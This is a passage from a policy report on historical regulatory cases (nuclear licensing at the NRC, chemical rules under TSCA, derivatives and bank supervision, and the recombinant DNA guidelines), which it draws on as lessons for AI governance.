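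The budget has also fallen, but less sharply than the headcount. The White House's request for fiscal year 2027 is nearly $80 million (8.1%) below the 2026 budget, which implies a fall from just under $1 billion to about $900 million. The request would also cut 196 full-time posts, or 7%, according to FedScoop's *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism*. That would leave roughly 2,600 posts, more than the number of people who worked at the agency in June, so much of the reduction would come from vacant posts.

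Reformers answer that the NRC is now doing better work with fewer people. It approved construction of the first BWRX-300, a small modular reactor, in 14 months, four months ahead of schedule. Most of the officials and outside parties the GAO interviewed were not worried about the NRC's ability to ensure safety or to review applications on time. Officials also estimated that new methods could reduce staffing needs by about 300 positions, more than half the net loss of staff. The 2007 episode also suggests that extra staff do not guarantee quick decisions.

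But one fast review is limited evidence. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told senators in May that the NRC was meeting its ambitious schedules largely because it was handling applications one at a time. He said the schedules would become harder to meet when several applications for different technologies arrived together (EIN Presswire's *Chairman Capito Asks NRC Commissioners About ADVANCE Act Implementation and Increased Efficiency*). He also said the most experienced people had left and interns and fellows would replace them. The GAO thought it was too soon to judge whether the new methods had made up for the departures.

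### Inspections and independence

Licensing times are easy to measure, but weaker regulation might cause harm at plants that are already running. In March 2026 Nilsen reported on an internal proposal to cut annual inspection hours by 40% overall, including cuts of 30% for reactor safety, 48% for security and 56% for emergency preparedness. The commissioners had not yet voted on the plan.

Jeremy Groom, an NRC official, defended the cuts by saying that these inspections now find few problems because plants have good practices. He may be right that inspectors could use their time better. But plants may have those practices partly because they expect inspections, in which case finding few problems is weak evidence that fewer inspections would be safe. An NRC employee who disliked the plan did not expect it to lead to a major accident, but did expect inspectors to miss more problems.

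The critics worry more about the NRC's independence. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists told Nilsen that Trump's orders had "essentially broken the independence of the NRC". Allison Macfarlane, a former NRC chair, compared the situation with Japan before the 2011 Fukushima meltdown, when regulators who were too close to the operator let it largely inspect itself. Nieh maintains that the NRC is still an independent regulator, though he said at the commission's March conference and again in June that "independence does not mean isolation" (Acharya, 2026, *‘Independence does not mean isolation’*).

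The NRC still has its own commissioners and its statutory powers, and nobody has shown that the White House has forced it to license an unsafe reactor. But its safety rules now need White House approval, so it has less freedom to displease the president than it had in 2024, and this president wants to quadruple nuclear capacity by 2050. In September the NRC proposed an overhaul of its reactor regulations, carrying out an order to refocus on encouraging nuclear power (Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs*). Encouraging nuclear power was half of the AEC's job until Congress took it away from the regulators in 1974. Political control of this kind also matters for the American AI testing centre, which has no comparable statute to protect it.

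The reforms are some evidence that early rules can be undone, since the NRC is rewriting regulations that had built up over decades. But they also give some reason to doubt that a future regulator will be strong. Within two years the NRC lost experienced staff and some of its independence while keeping nearly all its legal authority, and the inspection cuts would reduce the information it gets from the plants. Its staffing has also been poorly matched to its workload. It had about 4,000 staff when most of the expected applications fell through, and it has fewer than 2,500 as it prepares for the next wave of applications.

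## Chemical regulation under the Toxic Substances Control Act

Limited legal authority was the weak point in American chemical regulation, unlike in nuclear regulation. The Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) of 1976 let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ban dangerous chemicals, but the conditions were so hard to meet that in forty years the agency restricted only five of the chemicals, or groups of chemicals, already on the market. Congress didn't fix the problem until 2016, although its auditors had been describing it for more than twenty years.

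### How the 1976 act worked

Congress began debating the act in 1971, and both industry and environmental groups opposed it. According to the EPA Alumni Association's *Toxic Substances*, it passed only after several compromises, as Congress was adjourning in an election year. The act covers most industrial chemicals and leaves pesticides, food, drugs and cosmetics to other laws.

It treated new chemicals very differently from old ones. A company that wanted to make a new chemical generally had to notify EPA 90 days in advance, so the agency could object before production started. But about 62,000 chemicals were already in commerce when EPA began its reviews in 1979. As GAO's *Chemical Regulation* (2005) explains, the act allowed EPA to review these chemicals but did not require it to, and set no timetable. Companies could keep selling them unless EPA built a case against them, which took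 several steps:

1. EPA needed data. It could order companies to test a chemical only after finding that the existing data were insufficient, that testing was necessary, and that the chemical either might pose an unreasonable risk or involved substantial production and exposure.
2. It had to show that the chemical did present an unreasonable risk, or would do so, taking the costs of regulation into account.
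3. It had to choose the least burdensome requirement that would give adequate protection.
4. It had to support the rule with "substantial evidence", a stricter test than courts normally apply to federal rules.

The first step was partly circular, because EPA needed some evidence of risk or exposure before it could demand the tests that would produce better evidence. Officials told GAO that a single testing rule could take two to ten years. GAO's *Toxic Substances* (1991) found that in fifteen years EPA had received test results for only 22 chemicals and assessed 13 of them. By 2005 EPA had internally reviewed about 2% of the 62,000 chemicals and required tests for fewer than 200.

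EPA tried to get around the problem by negotiating voluntary tests, but in 1984 a federal court ruled that it could not substitute informal deals for the procedure in the act. In 1998 EPA reviewed the public data on 2,863 chemicals that companies made or imported at more than a million pounds a year. Only 7% had a full set of basic data on toxicity and behaviour in the environment, and 43% had none. Companies later volunteered data on most of these chemicals, but by 2005 they had still not done so for about 300.

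### The asbestos ban

Asbestos should have been an easy case, since scientists already knew that inhaling it causes cancer. EPA started work on regulating it in 1979, according to *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), the Fifth Circuit decision that struck down most of the resulting ban. An EPA panel reviewed more than a hundred studies, and in 1986 the agency concluded that asbestos posed an unreasonable risk. In 1989 it banned almost all asbestos products in three stages, ending in 1996. EPA estimated that the ban would cost $450 million to $800 million and save 202 lives over thirteen years, or 148 if future deaths are discounted.

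Manufacturers sued. In October 1991 the judges agreed that EPA could use TSCA against asbestos, but held that it had not justified a ban. EPA had compared a ban on asbestos manufacturing only with no further regulation under the act, and had not calculated the effects of any intermediate option. The judges said it should have started with the least burdensome option and worked upwards, weighing the costs and benefits at each step. They also faulted EPA for adopting a new method of estimating exposure after the hearings had closed, which raised the predicted benefits by more than a third.

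The court had other good reasons to be critical. EPA's own estimates, which the Fifth Circuit quoted, varied enormously from one product to another:

| Product | Cost of the ban | Lives saved | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaskets | $207–263 million | 32 | $6–8 million |
| Paper products | $4–5 million | 0.6 | $7–8 million |
| Coatings | $46–181 million | 3.3 | $14–54 million |
| Pipe | $128–227 million | 3 | $43–76 million |
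| Shingles | $23–34 million | 0.3 | $72–106 million |

Coatings, pipe and shingles accounted for about half of the rule's total cost but fewer than seven of the lives it was expected to save. EPA had also declined to assess the dangers of substitutes. The most likely replacement for asbestos pipe was PVC, and EPA had estimated in a separate proceeding that PVC plants might be causing as many as twenty cancer deaths a year.

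Brakes and similar products accounted for nearly three-quarters of the deaths the ban was meant to prevent. The judges thought EPA's work on these products was its most impressive, and that banning them would cost comparatively little per life saved. But they rejected this part of the ban too, because EPA had not studied whether asbestos-free replacement brakes would cause more road deaths, even though a study it had commissioned had raised that possibility.

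EPA spent ten years on its asbestos ban. The court let the ban stand mainly for new uses of asbestos and for products that companies had already stopped making when the rule came out.

### Twenty-five years without a new restriction

EPA published its last restriction on an existing chemical under the old law in 1990, the year before the court's decision. Rothschild (2024, *Harvard Environmental Law Review*) says the act was long considered "a dead letter" after the asbestos ban failed. In 2005 GAO cited congressional testimony that the process the court had laid down "may well be impossible". In 2006 EPA officials told GAO that the high legal standard had generally discouraged them from using their powers.

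*Toxic Substances Control Act* (GAO, 1994) had already blamed the law's high legal standards for how few chemicals EPA had restricted. In 2009 GAO was still asking Congress to reduce EPA's burden of proof, and *Chemical Regulation* (GAO, 2013) still counted only five restricted chemicals or classes. Officials knew what was wrong and had proposed remedies, so more information would not have helped much. This was also a case of policy drift, because the law stayed the same while EPA's inventory grew to more than 82,000 chemicals by 2005.

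The law only partly explains why EPA did not try again. The court had sent the rule back with fairly detailed instructions, and EPA could have written a narrower ban on the products that killed the most people. GAO also testified in 1994 that EPA preferred to use other environmental laws.

Other regulators and the market reduced exposure in the meantime. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut its workplace asbestos limit from 12 fibres per cubic centimetre of air in 1971 to 0.2 by 1991. Nearly all new vehicles already had asbestos-free disc brakes. TSCA's failure therefore did less harm than the long delay suggests. But workplace rules do not protect people from asbestos that escapes as products wear out, which was one of EPA's reasons for using TSCA.

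### New chemicals and the exemption for old ones

EPA was much more effective with new chemicals. GAO reported in 2005 that companies had submitted 32,000 for review and that EPA's reviews had led to action on more than 3,500 of them, or about 11%. Companies withdrew more than 1,600, sometimes after learning that EPA planned controls. EPA issued orders on more than 1,200 others, requiring measures such as worker protection or further tests. For about 570, companies had to notify EPA before starting a significant new use.

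EPA prevented less harm than these numbers imply, because some companies withdrew chemicals that simply did not look profitable enough to test. EPA usually had no test results, so it used models to estimate toxicity from similar molecules. It believed these models raised false alarms more often than they missed dangers, so it probably restricted some harmless chemicals. But it also stopped some real hazards early. Rules from 1984 still prohibit adding nitrites to certain metalworking fluids, where they would form a substance that causes cancer in laboratory animals.

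By comparison, EPA restricted fewer than one in ten thousand of the chemicals already in use. The old chemicals were surely not a thousand times safer. A company whose new chemical runs into regulatory trouble loses its development costs, while a ban on an established one affects factories and customers and gives the manufacturer a strong reason to sue. Engineering also makes established chemicals harder to ban. The judges thought a ban on asbestos brakes in new cars looked reasonable because manufacturers could design cars to work without them, but cars already on the road had brake systems designed for asbestos.

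Lawmakers therefore have reasons to go easy on whatever is in use when rules arrive, as the EU did when it postponed duties for AI systems already on sale. The longer they wait, the more products benefit. GAO put the number of new chemicals entering commerce at more than 700 a year in 2005. If the rate was similar in the 1970s, then between the start of the debate in Congress in 1971 and EPA's first reviews in 1979 about

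8 × 700 = 5,600

chemicals joined the exempt stock. If 11% of those deserved some kind of control, EPA lost the chance to deal with about 600 of them before anyone depended on them. The true number could be quite different, as nobody knows whether the 11% applies to earlier chemicals. But the calculation shows why delay can widen the capacity gap even if the future regulator is stronger. That regulator starts later and has more to do, and most of the additional work is of the harder kind.

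### The 2016 reform

In 2016 Congress passed the Lautenberg Act, which amended TSCA with bipartisan support. Bergeson & Campbell's *EPA To Reconsider Asbestos Part 1 Risk Management Rule Following Legal Challenge* (2025), an article by a law firm that advises chemical companies, describes the main changes for existing chemicals. Congress removed the "least burdensome" requirement and told EPA to decide whether a risk was unreasonable without considering cost. EPA now considers cost only when it chooses the restriction. Congress also set deadlines for reviewing existing chemicals.

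EPA gained this authority faster than the ability to use it. The agency selected the first ten chemicals in December 2016 and defined the scope of all ten reviews on time. But by February 2023, according to GAO's *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023), the agency had missed all but one of the later deadlines for evaluating and restricting those chemicals. GAO attributed the delays partly to poor workforce planning.

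The reform still made a difference. EPA has since issued rules on at least five existing chemicals (asbestos and four solvents), as many as in the previous forty years. It might have done more with steadier resources. Michal Freedhoff, who ran EPA's chemicals office under President Biden, told senators in March 2026 that about a quarter of EPA staff had left in the past year (National Law Review, *Senate Committee Examines Draft TSCA Legislation, Focusing on New Chemical Review*, 2026). She said EPA could not carry out further changes without more resources.

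The programme also depends on fees from companies. EPA's authority to collect them was due to expire on 30 September 2026. Marrapese (2026), in *Proposed TSCA Amendments*, warned that failing to renew it would put the programme "further underwater". In mid-November, renewal was still on the outgoing Congress's list of unfinished business.

### The new rules in court

EPA banned asbestos again in March 2024, 35 years after its first attempt. The rule phases out the remaining uses of chrysotile, the only type still used in the United States. These uses include brakes, gaskets and the diaphragms that some plants use to make chlorine. Industry groups argued that the rule was too strict, and unions and health groups wanted it to cover more.

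In June 2025, under President Trump, EPA asked the court to pause the case while it reconsidered the rule. Chemical Processing's *EPA Seeks Delay to Potentially Overturn Chrysotile Asbestos Ban* (2025) reported that the agency expected the reconsideration to take 30 months because of its backlog. EPA later defended the ban instead, according to E&E News' *EPA defends Biden-era asbestos ban in court*. On 19 November 2026 the Fifth Circuit dismissed all the challenges because none of the groups had shown that it had the right to sue. National Law Review's *Fifth Circuit Dismisses Challenges to EPA’s Asbestos Rule for Lack of Standing* (2026) explains that the ban remains in force, but the judges did not decide whether it was lawful.

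The ban does not remove the asbestos already in buildings. EPA originally excluded these "legacy uses" from its review, but another federal court ruled in 2019 that it could not. EPA (2021) then left them for a second part of the evaluation. Chemical Processing links asbestos to more than 40,000 cancer deaths a year, whereas EPA expected its 1989 ban to save about 200 lives over thirteen years. The two figures measure different things, but they suggest that most of the harm comes from asbestos that people had inhaled or installed before EPA tried to ban it.

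On 15 September 2026, the Fifth Circuit struck down the entire 2024 rule in which EPA had banned most uses of methylene chloride, a solvent found in paint strippers. The judges held that EPA had to assess each use separately, and that it had wrongly assumed workers would not wear protective equipment. EPA's exposure limits were about ten times stricter than OSHA's, according to Chemical Processing's *EPA’s Methylene Chloride Ruling Overturned*.

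As in the asbestos case, the court also found that EPA had not properly considered alternatives to a ban. The amended law no longer contains the words "least burdensome", but it still requires EPA to consider feasible alternatives and to go no further than necessary. National Law Review's *TSCA Upheaval* (2026) warns that, unless other courts disagree, the decision could disrupt EPA's work as much as the 1991 ruling did. Narrower rules may hold up better. A 2019 rule on methylene chloride in consumer paint strippers survived a challenge in a different appeals court.

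### The case for narrowing the law

The chemical industry believes the reform made EPA too cautious about new chemicals. Richard Engler, a chemist who testified for an industry coalition in March 2026, said EPA now finds that the vast majority of them may present an unreasonable risk. He said it even restricts some biodegradable substances that qualify for its own list of safer ingredients. If he is right, the review can keep older and more dangerous chemicals in use by delaying their replacements.

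Restricting existing chemicals also has drawbacks. The chlorine producer Olin warned in 2022 that an asbestos ban would reduce the supply of chlorine, which is needed for water treatment. It said that it had already closed plants with a capacity of 865,000 tonnes a year and that there were no acceptable substitutes for asbestos diaphragms. Olin had an obvious interest in saying so, but a sudden ban might still have done real damage. The 2024 rule gives companies time to adapt.

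Republicans in both chambers drafted bills in early 2026 to loosen the law. The House draft would limit reviews of new chemicals to the uses their makers identify and let EPA exempt chemicals that certain other countries have approved, according to Bergeson & Campbell's *House Releases Discussion Draft Of Legislation To Modernize TSCA* (2026). The House draft would also narrow reviews of existing chemicals to risks that are "more likely than not". The Senate draft focuses on new chemicals. EPA must now find that a new chemical "will not present" an unreasonable risk, and the draft would change this to "is not likely to present" one, according to The New Lede's *Senate GOP backs speedier chemical reviews; Dems cite health risks*.

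Faster reviews would help companies introduce safer substitutes, but weaker reviews would let more hazardous chemicals become established, and EPA has always found established chemicals much harder to restrict. Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 elections. Aidala (2026) thought the outgoing Congress might renew the fees but was unlikely to make larger changes to the law (*The “Blue Tsunami” Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters*).

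## Derivatives and bank supervision before and after 2008

Congress left the Toxic Substances Control Act, a weak law, alone for forty years. With over-the-counter derivatives, Congress went further and stopped a regulator from investigating the risks, which makes this the clearest example of deliberate deferral among the eight cases. The banking rules that followed the 2008 financial crisis also show how a government can build capacity and then lose some of it.

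A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate, a currency or the price of a bond. An over-the-counter (OTC) derivative is one that two parties negotiate privately rather than trade on an exchange. For example, a company with a variable-rate loan can protect itself against rising rates with an interest rate swap, in which it pays a bank a fixed rate and receives the variable rate.

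### The decision to wait

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, exempted most swaps between large institutions from its rules in 1993. The volume of the main over-the-counter derivatives grew about two and a half times between the end of 1994 and mid-1997. On 7 May 1998 the commission, chaired by Brooksley Born, asked the public whether the exemption still made sense. The CFTC's *Over-the-Counter Derivatives* raised possible rules on capital, record-keeping and reporting, but also invited evidence for loosening the existing conditions. The commission wrote that it had "no preconceived result in mind" and that new restrictions would not apply retroactively.

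The Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) objected immediately. In June they asked Congress to bar the CFTC temporarily from making new rules on swaps while regulators studied the market.

Their most serious reason was legal. Federal law required futures to trade on an exchange, so a court that decided a swap was really a future could void the contract, and the party that had lost money might not have to pay. The CFTC could exempt most swaps from this requirement, but not those based on company shares and certain other securities. By hinting that it had authority over swaps, the commission made some contracts riskier before it had written any rules. One participant in a 1999 discussion said worried clients had inundated his firm with calls, according to GAO's *The Commodity Exchange Act* (1999).

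Lawrence Summers, the Treasury's deputy secretary, gave several more reasons against further regulation (*Treasury Deputy Secretary Lawrence H. Summers Testimony Before the Senate Committee*). He said that the traders were mostly sophisticated institutions that could look after themselves, and that most of them already had a regulator. He also said that interest rates and currencies are harder to manipulate than the price of wheat, that derivatives helped businesses manage risk, and that the trade might move abroad. Notes from an April 1998 meeting show that officials also worried in private that the market "could flee to London" (POGO's *How the Clinton Team Thwarted Effort to Regulate Derivatives*). Summers saw no clear evidence that more regulation was needed and thought those who wanted it should have to provide that evidence. California's governor also asked for more evidence when he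 vetoed an AI bill in 2024.

These were good arguments against heavy rules on trading, but they had little bearing on the danger that one large trader's failure could bring down others. Summers named two reasons to regulate financial instruments: protecting small investors and preventing manipulation. He mentioned only briefly that derivatives might worsen a sudden fall in the market. Congress could also have solved the legal problem more narrowly, by declaring existing swaps valid while still letting a regulator collect information about them.

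Born objected in *Testimony of Brooksley Born* (1998) that a House bill would stop the CFTC from acting even in an emergency. She promised not to propose any rules before Congress reconvened in January 1999 but refused a longer delay, according to American Banker's *Regulator Thumped for Refusing 1-Year Swaps Rule Delay*.

In September 1998 the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management nearly collapsed. It had built up large debts, partly through derivatives. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York had no authority over the fund, but it feared wider damage and organised a meeting that led to a private rescue. The CFTC said the episode showed that OTC derivatives carried unknown risks. But GAO notes that CFTC staff had received the fund's audited accounts that March and found nothing worrying. More reporting would have helped only if the reports had shown what the fund owed and to whom.

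A month after the LTCM rescue, Congress barred the CFTC from proposing or issuing new rules on swaps until the end of March 1999. The fund's near-collapse did not lead to new regulation, perhaps because private firms had paid for the rescue.

The President's Working Group on Financial Markets published the promised study, *Over-the-Counter Derivatives Markets and the Commodity Exchange Act*, in November 1999. Born had left by then, and her successor signed it along with the heads of the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the SEC. They saw "no compelling evidence" of problems that would justify regulating swaps under the futures law, and recommended that the law exclude most swaps between sophisticated parties. But they wanted oversight of clearing houses, which stand between buyers and sellers and limit the damage if one of them cannot pay.

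The group also noticed that a few dealers belonged to insurance companies and other firms outside banking and securities regulation. These dealers had a small share of the market, and trading partners seemed to keep the dealers' risk-taking in check, so the group recommended only continued monitoring.

Congress broadly followed this advice in the Commodity Futures Modernization Act of December 2000, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Commodity Futures Modernization Act of 2000* explains. Unlike the temporary bar, which had lasted about five months, the new exclusions had no end date. The working group had accepted that regulation might become necessary later, but a regulator would now need another act of Congress to impose it. The act also kept the SEC from requiring routine reports on swaps linked to securities, which put off collecting the information that would have shown later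 officials whether they needed rules.

### The size of the market

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, surveys the OTC market twice a year.

| Date | Notional amount | Gross market value |
|---|---|---|
| June 2000 | $94 trillion | $2.6 trillion |
| June 2008 | $683.7 trillion | $20.4 trillion |
| December 2008 | $592.0 trillion | $33.9 trillion |

The figures for 2000 come from BIS's *The global OTC derivatives market continues to grow* (2000), and those for June 2008 come from BIS's *OTC derivatives market activity in the first half of 2008* (2008). The December figure for market value comes from Langton's *OTC derivatives market activity tumbles in second half of 2008* (2009), and the other December figures come from BIS's *Regular OTC Derivatives Market Statistics* (2009).

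The notional amount is the sum on which the parties calculate their payments, and in most swaps it never changes hands. Suppose a company and a bank agree an interest rate swap on $100 million. If the variable rate is one percentage point above the fixed rate, the bank owes the company

$100 million × 0.01 = $1 million

for that year. Gross market value measures what it would cost to replace all the contracts at current prices, so it is a better guide to risk. But it also overstates exposure. If one bank owes another $60 million on some contracts and is owed $50 million on others, only $10 million is at stake, provided that the law lets them offset the debts. After such netting, exposure in June 2000 was $937 billion, or about 1% of the notional amount. In the second half of 2008 the notional amount fell by 13% while gross market value rose by two-thirds, so someone watching only the headline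 figure would have thought the danger was receding.

Notional amounts are less misleading for sellers of credit default swaps, which work much like insurance on a bond. The buyer pays a regular fee, and the seller covers the loss if the borrower defaults. Someone who sells this protection on $100 million of bonds could owe most of that amount.

The working group had described a market in which interest rate and currency contracts made up 98% of the notional amount. Its members may have been right about those contracts, but the law also covered credit default swaps, which in 2000 were too new for the BIS survey to count separately. The volume of these swaps grew by an average of 45% a year in the three years to mid-2008.

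### AIG

The insurer American International Group (AIG) had a derivatives subsidiary, the kind of dealer the working group had thought too small to need new laws. The subsidiary sold $80 billion of credit default swaps on mortgage-backed bonds between March 2005 and autumn 2006, according to Kohlhagen (2010), who testified to the official inquiry into the crisis. Many buyers of the swaps could demand collateral from AIG when the bonds lost value, even if none had defaulted. Goldman Sachs asked for almost $2 billion in July 2007 (ThinkAdvisor, *Wall Street's Golden Goose*, 2011). In September 2008 the Federal Reserve helped AIG meet these demands, and taxpayers received about 80% of the company.

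Each buyer knew its own contracts, but no regulator kept a record of what AIG had promised all of them. Buyers also did less to restrain AIG than the working group had expected, because they trusted its high credit rating and often asked for no collateral at the start. Federal law barred state insurance regulators from regulating the swaps, Insurance Journal reported.

The Office of Thrift Supervision, a federal agency that mainly oversaw savings banks, had supervised AIG's parent company since 2000. It later said that its oversight of the subsidiary was limited because credit derivatives were unregulated, according to *Thrift regulator hits back at AIG criticisms*. This explanation is only partly convincing, because an agency responsible for the parent company had good reason to ask about commitments that could bankrupt it, even in an unregulated market. The agency would also have needed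 staff who could understand the answers.

### How far derivatives caused the crisis

Congress set up the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission to explain the crisis, but its members could not agree. The majority listed OTC derivatives among the main causes. In a passage read out at a 2011 U.S. House hearing, they argued that derivatives "fueled the mortgage securitization pipeline" by letting investors insure against losses on risky loans. Banks also used credit default swaps to create new securities that were further bets on the same mortgages. Gary Gensler, then head of the CFTC, likewise gave derivatives "a central role" in *Testimony of Chairman Gary Gensler Before the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission* (Gensler, 2010).

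One commissioner, Peter Wallison, blamed the crisis on decades of government policy that promoted home ownership. He wrote that the commission had never found evidence that unregulated derivatives contributed significantly to it, according to PropertyCasualty360 (2011). Kohlhagen went further, arguing that credit default swaps had delayed the crisis. In a separate dissent, *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Keith Hennessey* (2011), Hennessey and two colleagues rejected both "too little regulation" and "too much regulation" as explanations, but thought ineffective regulation and supervision were partly responsible for AIG's failure.

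The dissenters are right that derivatives did not create the bad mortgages, and whoever held those mortgages would have lost money anyway. AIG also lost heavily in a separate business, lending out securities and investing the cash it received in mortgage-related assets. Much of that business ran through insurance subsidiaries that state regulators supervised. But swaps multiplied the bets on mortgages and concentrated many of them in one company. Selling so much protection would have been much more expensive for AIG if it had had to put up collateral from the start. And if the swaps did delay the crisis, they gave lenders more time to make bad loans.

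Derivatives were therefore probably not the main cause of the crisis, but they made it worse, which is enough to count against the decision of 2000. Regulators could not monitor the market properly, and when AIG ran out of money the government had to choose quickly between an expensive rescue and a failure whose effects it could not predict.

### The Dodd-Frank Act and Silicon Valley Bank

Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act in July 2010, twelve years after Born's commission asked its questions. The act required dealers to register, report their swaps to central databases and put most standard swaps through clearing houses. It also abolished the Office of Thrift Supervision. It subjected banks with at least $50 billion in assets to stricter supervision, including regular stress tests, in which a bank has to show it could survive a recession.

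In 2018 Congress raised this threshold to $250 billion, with support from both parties, but let the Federal Reserve keep stricter rules for banks above $100 billion. The case for some change was reasonable. Barney Frank, one of the two lawmakers the 2010 act is named after, had said that $50 billion was too low, and complying with the rules is relatively more expensive for smaller banks. In 2019 the Federal Reserve used its discretion to relax many requirements for banks with between $100 billion and $250 billion in assets.

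Silicon Valley Bank grew from $71 billion in assets at the end of 2019 to $211 billion two years later. It put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. Most of its deposits were above the limit for federal insurance, so customers had a strong reason to leave at the first sign of trouble. On 9 March 2023 they withdrew more than $40 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next day.

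Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, published *Review of the Federal Reserve's Supervision and Regulation of Silicon Valley Bank* that April. He blamed the bank's managers first, but also found that supervisors had not appreciated how vulnerable the bank was as it grew, and had not made it fix the problems they found quickly enough. The bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. Barr also blamed weaker rules and a change in attitude after 2018. Staff told the reviewers they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before acting.

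According to Barr's review, under the liquidity rule that applied before 2019, the bank would have been about 9% short of the easily sold assets it needed in December 2022. That shortfall might have forced it to act earlier. But the stress tests of the time mostly assumed that interest rates would fall in a crisis, so the bank might well have passed them. The supervisors' slowness is harder to excuse, since they already had many of the relevant facts.

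The review also describes a widening capacity gap. From 2016 to 2022 the assets of the banking sector grew by 37%, while the Federal Reserve's supervisory staff shrank by 3%. Assets per supervisor therefore rose by a factor of

1.37 ÷ 0.97 ≈ 1.41,

or about 41%, in a field that had become a political priority only a few years earlier.

### Why financial rules tighten and loosen

The law professor John Coffee explains this pattern in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (2012). Banks are few and well organised, and each has a lot to gain from weaker rules. Investors and taxpayers are numerous, and each has too little at stake to spend much time on bank regulation. After a crash, public anger lets ambitious politicians overcome the banks' advantage and pass strict laws. Then voters lose interest, while the banks keep lobbying the agencies and Congress. Coffee calls this rise and fall in strictness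 a "regulatory sine curve".

Another law professor, Roberta Romano, is less gloomy about the relaxation. She argues in *Regulating in the Dark* (2012) that legislators who act during a crisis know too little about its causes and often write bad rules, so Congress should have to reconsider those rules after a few years. The $50 billion threshold partly supports her argument. Her argument and Coffee's can both be true, because the lobbyists who help remove a bad rule will also try to remove good ones.

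Coffee's account fits the history from 2010 to 2018 well, but it does not explain why some of the rules lasted. Capital is the shareholders' money that absorbs a bank's losses before depositors or taxpayers do. The largest American banks raised their main capital ratio from about 5.5% in early 2009 to about 12.5% in early 2017, and it has stayed roughly there since. The requirement to clear standard swaps also remains in place.

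Several things probably protected these rules. Capital standards come from an international agreement, and the published ratios make a large cut easy to notice. Banks had already raised the required capital and joined the clearing houses, so they had less to gain from repeal. A supervisor's willingness to press a bank is much less visible, and it can weaken without a vote in Congress.

Even capital rules are hard to strengthen without a major crisis. In July 2023, four months after Silicon Valley Bank failed, regulators proposed a large increase in capital requirements for big banks. The banks campaigned against it, and in September 2024 Barr announced a much smaller increase. The regulators did not adopt that one before the change of administration.

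### Supervision in 2026

Michelle Bowman, who succeeded Barr as vice chair for supervision in 2025, thinks examiners have spent too much time on paperwork and internal procedures. In late 2025 the Federal Reserve told them to concentrate on material financial risks. The case of Silicon Valley Bank partly supports her view, because a long list of findings did not make its managers deal with the falling value of its bonds. But in October 2025 she announced that the Federal Reserve Board's supervision division would shrink by about 30% by the end of 2026. Better priorities could make up for some of the lost staff, but a smaller division will find it harder to keep up with a bank that triples in size within two years.

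Regulators also relaxed a limit on how much the largest banks can borrow relative to their capital, effective April 2026. The change reduces the capital that the parent companies must hold by less than 2%, though the reduction is larger for their banking subsidiaries. Supporters expect banks to trade more government bonds. Barr, who had stayed on the Board, voted against the proposal.

The CFTC should have five commissioners, but in January 2026 it had only one, while Congress was considering making it responsible for much of the cryptocurrency market.

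## Genetic engineering rules from Asilomar to gene therapy

Congress let the derivatives market grow for years before regulating it. In genetic engineering, researchers themselves asked for limits before anyone had put the technique to practical use. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of this research in the United States, turned their advice into rules in 1976 and within about five years had exempted most experiments.

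### The pause and the Asilomar meeting

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists make by joining pieces from different organisms. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to combine bacterial genes with SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Another biologist, Robert Pollack, called him to object that the virus's genes might end up in a bacterium that can live in the human gut. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) traces the controversy to this experiment. Donald Fredrickson ran NIH during the dispute, so he was defending some of his own decisions.

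In July 1974, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, asked scientists to put off two kinds of experiments until someone had tried to evaluate the hazards. One kind would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. The eleven signatories included Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had helped invent the technique. Scientists had never before voluntarily paused experiments in a new field, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*.

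The pause lasted about six months. From 24 to 27 February 1975, 155 people met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to decide how to resume the work. On the last day they debated a draft statement section by section and voted by show of hands. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues record in *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA* that an overwhelming majority agreed most research could go ahead if every experiment had adequate containment. Containment would be partly physical, such as sealed laboratories, and partly biological, such as safer bacteria for the experiments, which participants started designing in their free time at the conference.

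### The 1976 guidelines

NIH had set up a Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) in October 1974. The committee turned the Asilomar principles into detailed guidelines, which Fredrickson issued in June 1976. The guidelines defined four levels of physical containment, from P1, an ordinary laboratory with standard equipment, to P4, a specially designed laboratory for potentially dangerous organisms, where researchers wore protective equipment such as full-body suits. The guidelines also ruled out some work for the time being, including the deliberate release of modified organisms into the environment.

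At first the guidelines applied only to NIH-funded research. Other federal agencies then adopted them for their own grants, and most companies chose to comply. In 1977 and 1978 Congress considered several bills that would have gone further, such as by licensing laboratories or stopping all the research until someone had assessed the risks. Two major bills got through committee, but neither reached a vote of the full House or Senate.

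It is hard to say how many experiments the rules delayed or what those experiments would have found. Researchers whose work required high containment had to find a suitable laboratory or wait for one. Scientists also spent a lot of time on the dispute itself. Fredrickson describes about five years of hearings, town meetings, draft laws and attempts to block the research in court. Some of that conflict might have happened without the guidelines, since many people outside science were alarmed.

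### How NIH loosened the rules

By 1978 NIH had concluded that the original guidelines were unnecessarily strict. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982), a history written for Congress, lists the changes that followed.

| Date | Main change |
|---|---|
| December 1978 | NIH reissues the guidelines with a procedure for revising them |
| January 1980 | Lower containment for some experiments with *E. coli* K-12, and less paperwork for many researchers who use it |
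| November 1980 | Lower containment for further organisms |
| July 1981 | Exemption for research with K-12 and a few other organisms |
| April 1982 | Simpler guidelines, still mandatory for institutions with NIH funding |

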